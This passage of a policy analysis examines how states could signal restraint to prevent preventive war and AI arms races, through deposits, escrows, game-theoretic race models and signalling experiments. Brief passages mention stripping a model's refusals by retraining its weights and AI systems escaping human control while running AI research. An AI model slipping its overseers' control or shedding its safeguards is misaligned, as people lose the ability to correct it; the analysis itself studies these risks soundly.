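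They identify two obstacles. One is the power shift problem, which is that a signal sent today must stay convincing even if the United States becomes far stronger. Good behavior now reveals little, as Yoder argued of rising states in general. Penalties that look large now could also become trivial. If powerful AI made the American economy ten times bigger, a fine equal to 1% of today's national income would be only 0.1% of the new national income.

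The type shift problem is that a state's aims may change between sending a signal and gaining dominance. Rosato similarly argued that new leaders may take over or current ones may change their minds. Patell and Guest add that the prospect of dominance may itself make leaders more aggressive. No official has ever held that much power, so a record of moderation in ordinary times is a poor guide to how one would use it. A cautious rival may therefore assume the worst.

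An appendix to the paper gives a formula for this. The rival attacks if the chance that a restrained leader will turn aggressive is greater than the rival's loss from a war now divided by its loss from being trampled later. If the rival would lose 8 from a war and 100 from being trampled, it attacks at any chance above 8%, even if it is quite sure that the leader means well today.

### Why an upfront payment fails

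In the last section, a signal that cost 8 worked because trust was worth 10 to an honest sender and only 6 to a dishonest one. A decisive advantage could make trust worth more to the dishonest sender. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to the leading state, whether restrained or aggressive. An aggressive state also gets to dominate its rival afterward, which is worth another 5, so trust is worth 15 to it and only 10 to a restrained state.

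| Sunk cost | Restrained state (trust is worth 10) | Aggressive state (trust is worth 15) | What payment would tell the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Pays | Pays | Nothing |
| 12 | Does not pay | Pays | The sender is aggressive |
| 16 | Does not pay | Does not pay | (nobody pays) |

There is no price that a restrained state would pay and an aggressive one would not. Between 10 and 15, the signal is worse than useless, because only an aggressive state would think it worth the money. Patell and Guest prove that, in their model, any sunk cost high enough to deter an aggressive state also deters a restrained one. They conclude the same about installment costs, which a state also bears whatever it does with its lead. They see some use for sunk costs as a supplement, since voters may be angrier about a broken promise if the country spent heavily on it.

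The proof assumes that both kinds of state value peace equally. A restrained leader who also expects decades of trade with the rival might value trust at 20, and then a sacrifice worth between 15 and 20 would work. But the larger the gains from dominance, the less likely trade is to outweigh them.

### Promises and deposits

A penalty that depends on what the state does is more useful. Suppose the leading state hands over a deposit of 6, which it recovers only if it leaves its rival alone. An aggressive state would gain 5 by betraying its rival but lose the 6, so it keeps its word, as a restrained state does. Both kinds of state hand over the deposit because both want to avoid a war. The rival therefore doesn't learn which kind it faces, but it no longer needs to know, because either kind will leave it alone. The deposit only has to exceed the 5 gained from betrayal, not the 15 that trust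 is worth.

In the model, a public promise (tying hands) deters betrayal in the same way if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. The two kinds of state would behave differently only in the unusual case where an aggressive state would rather fight now than hold a lead it could not use, perhaps because it expects its rival to catch up.

Patell and Guest doubt that damage to reputation alone would be a large enough penalty for breaking an assurance. Voters are less likely to punish a broken assurance than a broken threat, as Yoder noted, and even less likely if the country benefits. Foreign governments usually punish bad faith by withholding cooperation later, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation. A leader might still prefer being admired to ruling the world as a tyrant, so some penalty would remain, but it would probably be too small.

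Patell and Guest consider reducible costs, such as the deposit, to be among the more promising signals because they don't depend on anyone's disapproval. However, the deposit may have to be very large. A deposit of 6 deters a gain of 5, but if powerful AI made dominance worth 500, the deposit would have to exceed 500. A state that made the deposit and was attacked anyway would lose the deposit on top of the war's costs.

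Patell and Guest's main proposal for putting this into practice is an escrow, in which a third party holds the assets. If the United States got its money back on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until then to act. They therefore suggest housing many American AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could use the chips remotely for as long as they liked, but the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States seriously harmed a rival's interests.

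The right amount to deposit is hard to set because a sum large enough to deter an aggressive state may be too large for any government to accept. One speculative answer is to deposit things AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. The United States might also take the assets back by force. The custodian could reduce that risk by destroying them as soon as it detected an attack, so that an aggressor would have to strike its rival and the custodian at once. But the custodian would still have to be willing to defy a superpower that had just attacked someone else.

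A related idea, automatic degradation, works without the custodian. For example, a switch could cut the power to important military data centers if sensors detected an American first strike. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted otherwise. But an adversary could try to trigger the penalty with false evidence, and the larger the penalty, the more certain the United States would want to be that false evidence could not trigger it.

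### Taking the option away

A state that faces a penalty for betraying its rival can still choose to do so and accept the penalty. Patell and Guest describe "foreclosure guarantees," which would make betrayal extremely difficult or impossible. For example, the United States could build AI systems that lack the most threatening capabilities, such as the ability to design radically new weapons, or systems that have these capabilities but refuse to use them even when their operators ask.

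Patell and Guest raise serious objections to their own idea. Threatening capabilities may appear as a by-product of general ability, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. A model's refusals are unreliable, and anyone who has its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) can cheaply train it to stop refusing. A rival would therefore need proof that nobody had altered the model after an inspection. Even a model that did no weapons work could make scientific discoveries that others turned into weapons, and a ban broad enough to prevent this would block much useful research.

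AI systems also help to build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the guarantee on to the next. Nobody knows how to do this reliably. A method that worked might be dangerous, because it could prevent engineers from correcting an AI system that has the wrong goals, and someone could use it to make bad principles permanent.

A more modest step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their AI systems to behave. Patell and Guest think this would be a useful signal even if officials could get around the clause fairly easily. The signal would probably be weak, since the United States has already promised in the UN Charter to respect sovereignty. It would be stronger if models reliably obeyed the clause and the government made it hard to remove.

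Active shields, an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler, would apply the same principle to weapons. An active shield could fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would need to be sure that the limits were real, that the United States was not secretly building replacements without those limits, and that shields made up a large part of its arsenal. The weapons would also have to be hard to fool. Their owner might fake an attack to unlock them, while an enemy might disguise a real attack to keep them locked. During negotiations, each side would have a reason to favor attack-detection criteria that it secretly knew how to trick.

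A geographical limit would be simpler because the weapon would only have to determine its location. Patell and Guest mention a nuclear missile that disables itself when it enters an adversary's airspace. Such a missile also could not be used to retaliate against that adversary, so a nuclear power would be unlikely to rely mainly on such missiles for its defense.

Patell and Guest offer the escrows, shields and automatic penalties as ideas to explore. They think it very unlikely that the United States would give up so much sovereignty today, and are not sure it should.

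### Laws and officials

American institutions could provide some reassurance sooner. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, codifying how the government uses AI, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. Under current law, a president who uses force without prior authorization has to report to Congress within 48 hours and end hostilities within 60 days, but past administrations have argued that some operations do not count as hostilities.

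New laws would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 defined significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-enabled first strike, which might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Covert action is another gap, because in extraordinary circumstances the president can inform only a small group of congressional leaders and can keep renewing that restriction.

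Closing these gaps would make it harder for a president to trample a rival in secret or on impulse, but it would reassure the rival less if Congress was likely to approve such action. Regular diplomacy may help more with the type shift problem, since repeated contact lets a rival check whether American aims are changing. Each assurance would still be cheap talk, but a change in what officials said could be a warning.

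### When the rival is unsure

So far the rival has been almost certain that the United States will become dominant. Real governments are likely to be much less sure, and this makes Patell and Guest more hopeful. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 0.5 chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage. If it can, there is a 0.5 chance that the United States will be the one to get it, and if it does, a 0.4 chance that it will trample the rival. Multiplying these gives

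0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10

A 10% chance is above the 8% threshold in the earlier example, so the rival attacks. If restraint measures halved the last figure to 0.2, the product would fall to 5% and the rival would hold back. The measures could therefore work without proving that the United States was harmless. They might also be temporary, because a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

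Restraint measures can also raise the other two estimates, because special rules for AI-derived weapons might suggest that such weapons are coming. If the rules halved the chance of abuse but raised each of the other figures to 0.7, the product would be 0.098, almost unchanged. Patell and Guest recognize this danger but think the benefits probably outweigh it, since a change in the rules is only weak evidence that a decisive advantage is coming.

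The threshold matters at least as much as the probabilities. If the rival would lose 40 rather than 8 in a war between nuclear powers, it would attack only if the danger exceeded 40%. The example also assumes that an attack would stop the American program. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping it, the original threshold would double to 16%.

### Can rivals trust a dominant state?

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states cannot trust their rivals with superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. American assurances of peaceful use, they argue, would not reassure Russia, for example. Hendrycks and Khoja would prefer that states deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them, and they expect this pressure to lead governments toward verification. Patell and Guest respond that Hendrycks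 and Khoja overlook the possibility that a state could build trust deliberately.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger argument, which is about losing control of AI. They think the most plausible route to dominance is for AI systems to take over AI research and improve very quickly, with little human oversight. The government that started this process might lose control of the resulting AI, which would threaten its allies as well as its enemies. Evidence of the government's good intentions would not reassure a rival that feared this outcome. Escrows and public promises would not help much either, because they give leaders a reason to behave well but do nothing to control the AI.

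Others doubt that AI will allow one state to dominate a nuclear-armed rival. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, argue that AI will have limited power to give a state total dominance as long as nuclear states can retaliate after an attack. Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A disarming strike would be extremely complex and nobody could test it realistically in advance, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and isolate its computers from outside networks. But Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large enough lead in AI could overcome the threat of retaliation.

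The limits on AI's military advantage may extend beyond nuclear weapons. Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose, because opponents in war avoid predictable behavior. Germany's brilliant plan to conquer France in 1940 could have ended in disaster if the Allies had understood it sooner. New weapons also prompt new defenses, as drones have in Ukraine. And the United States won in battle in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose its preferred governments there. Weisiger concludes that preventive war over AI should be unlikely if leaders recognize these limits.

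Leaders act on what they believe. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that a state could attack out of fear of a disarming strike that was technically impossible. Nuclear weapons discourage an attack by making dominance harder to achieve and a preventive war more destructive. But a government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent soon may feel pressure to act while its weapons still work.

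Estimates of the overall risk vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. They place Zachary Burdette and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that AI probably won't cause the next big war, at the low end. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* breaks the question into variables that shape the danger of preventive war. That seems better than a single forecast, since the numbers above show how easily the answer can change.

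### Other ways to prevent an attack

Several researchers have proposed strategies that depend less on proving good intentions. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026), suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. These promises address a different fear from the one Patell and Guest discuss, since they reassure the state that is ahead in AI as well as the one that is behind. Mazarr admits that trust is too low for promises to be enough and relies more on resilience, such as dispersed AI facilities and better cybersecurity.

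Mazarr also expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment when a country could gain absolute dominance. If that is right, Powell's model gives some grounds for optimism, because rivals have more room to reach a deal when power shifts gradually. Mazarr reported that Chinese experts did not seem to expect a sudden strategic disadvantage, but accepted that this could change if a clear threshold appeared.

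Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about rivals' capabilities and intentions, and that a faster, more open race could make relations more stable. Greater openness would reduce misjudgments, but it would not solve the commitment problem. In Powell's model, a fast shift in power causes war even though all sides have complete information.

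*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. A rival has less reason to attack if it expects the attack to fail. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protecting AI projects in ways that others might see as a drastic escalation. A rival that sees a data center being moved underground could conclude that it has to act before the work is finished.

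CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (January 2026), by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, also recommends restraint but means something different by it. The report wants the United States to take on fewer military commitments, rely more on trade and diplomacy, and invest in AI at home. It does not treat China's pursuit of AI dominance as an existential threat. A country that followed this advice for years might look less aggressive, because it would have given up chances to use force abroad. But the report also recommends that the United States lead the world in AI and replace some of its troops with machines, and a worried rival might pay more attention to those goals.

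## Theory: how wrong guesses about intentions feed an arms race

A government that fears its rival's AI program may start a larger one. That may be prudent if the rival was already aggressive, but if the rival was only worried, the new program gives it a real reason to race, and both states end up racing even though they wanted to hold back. Simple game theory models show when this can happen and when better knowledge of intentions would prevent it.

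### Two games that look alike

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to race to build AI weapons or hold back, without knowing the other's choice.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| A races | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

The best outcome for both states is that neither races. But if A puts the chance that B will hold back at *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to A, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is worthwhile only if *p* is at least 2/3. If *p* is 60%, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 2.6, so A races. If B has the same doubts, both states race and get 2 each, instead of the 4 each they would get if both held back.

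Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. Jervis used Rousseau's version, in which hunters who stay at their posts will share a stag, but any of them may run off after a rabbit for fear that someone else will. If state A races against a state that would have held back, it loses 1 point (it gets 3 instead of 4), and if it holds back against a state that races, it loses 2. Because mistaken trust loses A twice as much, A needs odds of at least two to one, or a probability of 2/3, that the other state will hold back before it does the same.

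Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) point out in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* that trust also has to be mutual. Suppose A is certain that B is peaceful, but B thinks there is only an even chance that A is peaceful. B will race, and if A knows what B thinks, A has to race too. Even two states that know each other to be peaceful may race if each expects the other to race.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because a lead in AI would let its owner dictate terms, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever A believes. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma. Even a state that was certain its rival would hold back would race, because it would get 5 instead of 4. Better knowledge of the rival's intentions can therefore prevent a race in the first game but not in this one. As the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 4, a state needs more confidence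 in its rival's restraint to hold back. It must be 80% sure when the payoff is 3.5, and at 4 any doubt is enough to make it race.

Jervis notes that cooperation becomes possible in a prisoner's dilemma if the players expect to keep meeting indefinitely. If each state holds back for as long as the other does, a state that races gets 5 in the first year and 2 in each later year, instead of 4 every year. Racing is then the worse choice for any state that values next year's payoff at more than a third of this year's. If the other side needs two years to notice, that threshold rises to 58%. A state therefore needs to know promptly what its rival is doing, whatever the rival's intentions. However, a race that gives the winner a decisive strategic advantage happens only once.

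Jervis thought that fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. If holding back alone were worth 1 instead of 0 in the first game, the trust required would fall from 67% to 50%. Opponents of a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb similarly argued that America had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. A state that could catch up quickly in AI can also more safely trust its rivals. But if its safety comes from being much stronger than everyone else, its rivals will feel less safe.

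### How fear confirms itself

In the spiral model, each side arms because it is afraid, and the other side takes this as proof of hostility. Scholars have often blamed psychological bias for this misreading. Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) shows that a military buildup can make rivals more afraid even if they reason correctly, because an aggressive state is more likely to build up than a peaceful one.

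Acemoglu and Wolitzky add the possibility that one side misreads what the other has done. Suppose A is peaceful and holds back, but there is a 10% chance that B's analysts will conclude it is racing. B starts out 80% confident that A is peaceful, and assumes that a hostile state would certainly race. After a false alarm, the chance that A is peaceful falls to

0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 29%

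which is far below 2/3, so B races. A knows that it held back, so it sees B racing for no apparent reason and concludes that B may be hostile. When A races in response, B thinks its analysts were right.

What happens next depends on whether A can find out about the false alarm. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated version of the game, two peaceful states eventually learn to cooperate if both can see when a misreading has occurred, but they can become trapped in permanent conflict if misreadings stay private. Governments therefore have good reason to tell a rival what they think they have seen, although intelligence agencies dislike revealing what they know. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suspect that misreadings are more common where military activity is hard to observe, as in cyber operations. Much military AI work is probably hard to observe too.

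Scholars disagree about how common such tragedies are. Kydd concluded that spirals between states that want only security are probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves, because a state that looks hostile usually is hostile when information is decent. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when states interact repeatedly, because one misreading can start a long conflict. In their model, peaceful states may fight with substantial probability even when misreadings are very rare. Both results follow from their assumptions, so neither settles how often these spirals happen in practice.

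### Reassurance in steps

Moving first in public can reduce how much a state must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose state B sees state A's choice before acting, and a peaceful B would match it. Holding back gives A a payoff of 4 if B is peaceful and 0 if B is hostile, while racing gives it 2 either way. A therefore does better by holding back if it is more than 50% confident that B is peaceful. If there is a 10% chance that a peaceful B will misread A's restraint and race, that threshold rises to 56%. If the chance is 25%, moving first no longer reduces the trust A needs.

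Kydd's central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that states with too little trust to cooperate can reassure each other through costly signals, if trustworthy states will take more risk for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. Dividing the contest into two rounds shows why. Suppose each state thinks there is an even chance that the other is peaceful, which is too little trust for it to hold back in a single-round contest. A peaceful state has the payoffs of the first game, and a hostile state has the payoffs of the second game. Each state holds back in the second round only if it is peaceful and its rival held back in the first. The table shows each kind of state's expected payoff if its rival believes that only peaceful states hold back in the first round.

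| Share of the stakes in the first round | Peaceful state holds back first | Peaceful state races | Hostile state pretends first | Hostile state races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 | Both hold back, so the rival learns nothing |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | Only the peaceful state holds back |
| 80% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.2 | Neither holds back |

The step works if between half and two-thirds of the stakes are in the first round. If the share is smaller, a hostile state will sacrifice the first round to win the second, and if it is larger, a peaceful state will not risk the step. With these payoffs, some step will work as long as each side has at least 29% trust in the other. The right step is smaller when trust is lower. At 40% trust, it is between 43% and 50% of the stakes.

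A reassuring step should therefore be small enough that the state taking it could withstand the harm if its rival turned out to be hostile, but large enough to hurt a state that is only pretending to be peaceful. A press tour of a data center would be too small to hurt a pretender. Brundage suggests that states and companies could take turns sharing information about their AI work as trust grows, which would limit the risk of each step. But if each disclosure were trivial, a hostile state could keep reciprocating until the exchange reached something it cared about.

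Rewarding every cooperative step also has a drawback. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* finds a tension between encouraging cooperation now and building trust for later. A state that is sure to be rewarded for cooperating has a reason to cooperate whatever its aims, so its cooperation is weaker evidence of what those aims are.

### When mistaken trust is the danger

The deterrence model describes the opposite mistake. A challenger is tempted to expand, and a defender threatens to retaliate if it does. If the defender wrongly believes that the challenger is merely nervous, it may offer concessions, and the challenger may conclude that the defender will not fight. Notes on Jervis's *War and Misperception* at adambrown.info associate this model with the Second World War and the spiral model with the First.

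According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, in both the spiral and deterrence models, states cause war through policies they wrongly expect will make the other side comply. In the spiral model, a state threatens and frightens a rival that wanted only security. In the deterrence model, a state is conciliatory toward a rival that wants more than it can be given. The remedy for one mistake makes the other worse, so a large increase in spending on military AI could restrain an opportunist but alarm a peaceful state. A unilateral cut could reassure the peaceful state but embolden the opportunist.

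Neither mistake is clearly safer to risk. In the first game above, mistaken trust lowers a state's payoff by 2. Mistaken fear lowers it by only 1 if the peaceful rival doesn't respond, but if the rival starts racing too, the frightened state gets 2 instead of 4 and loses as much as it would from mistaken trust. Planners who prepare for the worst without considering the rival's reaction therefore underestimate how much their state could lose.

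In *Arms Races and Arms Control*, Kydd also modeled the hawks' view that arms races come from a real conflict of interest and uncertainty about which side can better bear the cost. Two such rivals could race even if they understood each other's aims perfectly, because each could still be unsure how much the other is able and willing to spend.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

In the games so far, each state either races or holds back. In other models, a race is already under way, and the competitors choose how much safety to give up to win. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level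 is the probability that its AI works, and otherwise there is a disaster.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

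| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the big risks. The stronger team wins, so the danger is serious only if both are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, because its rival would try to overtake it if it were any more careful. The chance of disaster is then 80%. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when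 enmity and μ are both low, as the last row shows.

The highest score always wins in this model, which leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it with a parameter they call decisiveness, *m*. If two states' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

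where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A state with a lead of 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, since a little corner-cutting then buys a much better chance of victory.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing capabilities makes states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but take more risks if they learn they are close. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy until *m* reaches about 6, because the drop in competition outweighs the added risk-taking. The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore applies mainly to races in which a small lead almost guarantees victory.

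Decisiveness is hard to measure, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments to judge it to be high when they are confident about how research will progress. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. This link between confidence and perceived decisiveness complicates Sarah Kreps's case, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, for a faster and more open AI race. Openness may help while progress is unpredictable, but if a faster race comes with clearer prospects of success, the race may become more decisive and openness more dangerous. Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is itself a danger because fierce competition rewards companies and countries for neglecting safety and security.

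### Showing strength and showing aims

Enmity in these models depends partly on what each side thinks the other would do with a victory. A state that convinces its rival of its good intentions should therefore lower enmity. In *Racing to the Precipice*, lower enmity always reduces the danger, but revealing capability may increase it. Inspections meant to show good intentions may also reveal capability, for example by showing the number and quality of a data center's chips.

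Suppose two secretive rivals disclose everything, and what they learn about each other's aims cuts their enmity from 1 to 0.5. If μ is 1.5, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 30%. If μ is 4, the chance rises from 8% to 12%, because the rivals now know when the race is close, and the extra trust only partly offsets the danger this adds. But secrecy can get in the way of the trust that agreements need, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. The best disclosure would show how a state is using its AI systems without showing how good they are.

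Aims can also change how a gap in capability affects risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues report earlier work by Stafford and others, which found that a larger gap makes a race riskier when enmity is high and safer when it is low. A state far behind a rival it does not much fear can give up, but it may take risks to catch up if it hates that rival.

### Which game are states playing?

No one can tell from these models which game the United States and China, or any other pair of states, are in. Distrustful states race in both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, so an observer who sees two states racing cannot tell whether better information would stop them. Asking their leaders is not much help, because leaders in either game could promise to hold back if the rival does, whether or not they meant it.

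The two states may also value a lead differently. If a lead is worth 5 to one and 3 to the other, the first will always race, and the second will have to race as well once it realizes this. Officials within one government may also disagree about what a lead is worth, especially when they disagree about what AI will be able to do. The games differ most clearly in how a state acts when it is confident that its rival is holding back, and rival governments are seldom that confident.

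The race models also rest on quantities that nobody has measured, such as enmity and decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume everyone agrees on how decisive the race is. They suggest that without this assumption, a state might cut corners just because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. They treat the amount of information as given, although real states spy on each other and choose what to disclose.

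### How smaller wars may feed the race

States also buy weapons because of wars they are not fighting. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that smaller wars, and wars between a great power and a weaker state, serve as testing grounds for military AI and so speed up racing between great powers. It presents the first of the argument's two steps, that fighting speeds up the development and spread of AI weapons, as the more secure. The war in Ukraine has cut development cycles from years to months, and one Ukrainian system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share battlefield lessons.

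The second step is that this progress feeds an arms race that makes war between great powers more likely. The paper gives three reasons. Weapons that seem to favor the attacker encourage states to strike first, faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, and past arms races have been most dangerous between established rivals. But cheap drones have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armored attacks in Ukraine, so the new weapons may favor defense. Arms races also do not reliably lead to war, and governments might have bought many of the same systems without a demonstration in battle. The paper calls the resulting increase in the risk of great-power war "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest".

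That caution seems right, and the distinction between a race and parallel modernization matters for judging intentions. If China and the United States both buy thousands of autonomous drones after watching the war in Ukraine, each may be copying what worked there. But each will see the other arming and could easily conclude that its rival's drones are meant for use against it.

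## Experiments: how people judge signals in surveys and wargames

In formal models, a government judges a signal by working out how much a deceiver would lose by sending it. Real observers may not reason this way, so researchers run survey experiments in which they give randomly assigned groups slightly different versions of the same story and compare the answers. Because the groups are random, a difference in the answers that is too large to be luck must come from the changes to the story. Most of these experiments use threats to test whether people believe in a state's resolve. Fewer test reassurance, and only a handful involve AI.

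### Does a higher price make a threat more believable?

Quek tested all four cost mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read that Country X and Country Z were disputing a piece of territory, and that X had sent a signal threatening war if Z did not withdraw. Quek left the countries nameless so that respondents' opinions of real countries, such as Russia, would not affect their answers. Each respondent then read that the signal carried one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly.

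Respondents judged how likely X was to carry out its threat, on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average scores:

| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high sunk cost raised the score by 0.85, and a high reducible cost raised it by 1.84. Except with reducible costs, paying 2 produced slightly lower average scores than paying nothing, though chance could explain the difference. Respondents knew the scale went up to 10, so they knew X had chosen to pay little. Quek sees the lower scores as support for Fearon's idea that a half-hearted signal suggests weak resolve.

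Quek concludes that each mechanism can improve credibility when costs are high, but the evidence for installment costs is weak. A high installment cost scored only 0.35 above a costless one, and a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if installment costs had no effect. Quek suggests that people discount costs the sender has yet to incur. However, tied-hands costs also lie in the future, and they raised the score by 0.46, only slightly more. With only about 140 readers per version, a true difference of 0.35 would reach statistical significance about three times in ten, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether installment costs are weaker.

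The column for costless signals is another reason for caution. Someone who cared only about cost should have scored all four of these signals the same, yet the averages run from 3.11 to 4.45. The signals differed only in wording, which moved the average more than a high sunk cost did. In the reducible-cost version, readers learned that X would "get back" a value of 0 if it carried out its threat, which may have made the threat sound pointless. The large rise for reducible costs is partly due to this low starting point. A low reducible cost scored 4.04, less than a costless threat in Quek's tied-hands wording. It seems safe to conclude that a high cost makes a threat more believable, but the ranking of the mechanisms might change with different wording.

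Cheap talk also did better than theory predicts. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of the people who read about a purely verbal threat thought X would probably carry it out. But no group read about the dispute without a threat, so the experiment can't show whether the threat persuaded people or they already expected X to fight.

### When the sender and the receiver disagree

Survey respondents lose nothing by misjudging Country X, but *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) had earlier used games in which players' rewards depended on their choices. Senders behaved much as Fearon's theory predicts, and those randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs. Contrary to the theory, receivers were about equally likely to back down whether or not the sender had sunk costs. A threat that cost nothing deterred 51% of receivers in an online game and 56% in a laboratory game with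 participants from MIT.

The costly signal in these games cost 2 out of 10, which in theory was enough because only a resolved sender should have been willing to bear it. The later survey suggests why the signal failed, since a sunk cost of 2 made no difference there either. People may look for a cost that seems large without asking whether it would be too large for a bluffer. If so, senders who follow the theory and spend just enough to distinguish themselves from bluffers will often spend too little.

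A gap like this could do harm beyond wasting the gesture. Suppose a government lets foreign inspectors into a data center and loses some valuable secrets. It may expect its rival to relax. If the rival does not, the government may conclude that the rival never wanted peace, when the rival may just not have noticed how much the government gave up.

Audience costs can also go unnoticed. Many experiments have found that citizens disapprove of their own leader for making a threat and backing down. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) points out that this disapproval makes a threat credible only if people in the target country recognize it, and that whether they do may depend on how the threatening state is governed. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2019), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo found that American respondents saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies, although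 theorists have often expected democracies to make more believable threats because their leaders answer to voters.

### Do leaders read signals differently?

A few researchers have run experiments with people who, unlike ordinary citizens, might have to decide whether to believe a rival's threats. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. Both tying hands and sinking costs made a state look more resolved to the politicians and to the public. But the politicians differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals, and these differences followed their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience.

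This fits poorly with signaling theory, which usually treats the receiver as a single actor with one estimate of how much a bluff would hurt the sender. A signal may convince one cabinet but not the next, even if the sender has done nothing different and the new ministers are just as experienced. A government planning to spend money or give up secrecy to send a signal would benefit from finding out who will judge it.

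Broader evidence suggests that politicians and citizens respond alike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, cite a review by Joshua Kertzer of 162 experimental effects measured in both groups. In over 98% of cases the two groups did not differ in the direction of the effect, and in almost 90% they did not differ in its size. However, samples of politicians are usually small, and a small sample can hide a fairly large difference. Schwartz and Horowitz also note that other studies have found relatively large gaps between elites and the public on nuclear issues. Nobody has done enough experiments on AI to know whether similar gaps exist there.

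### Reassurance meets more doubt

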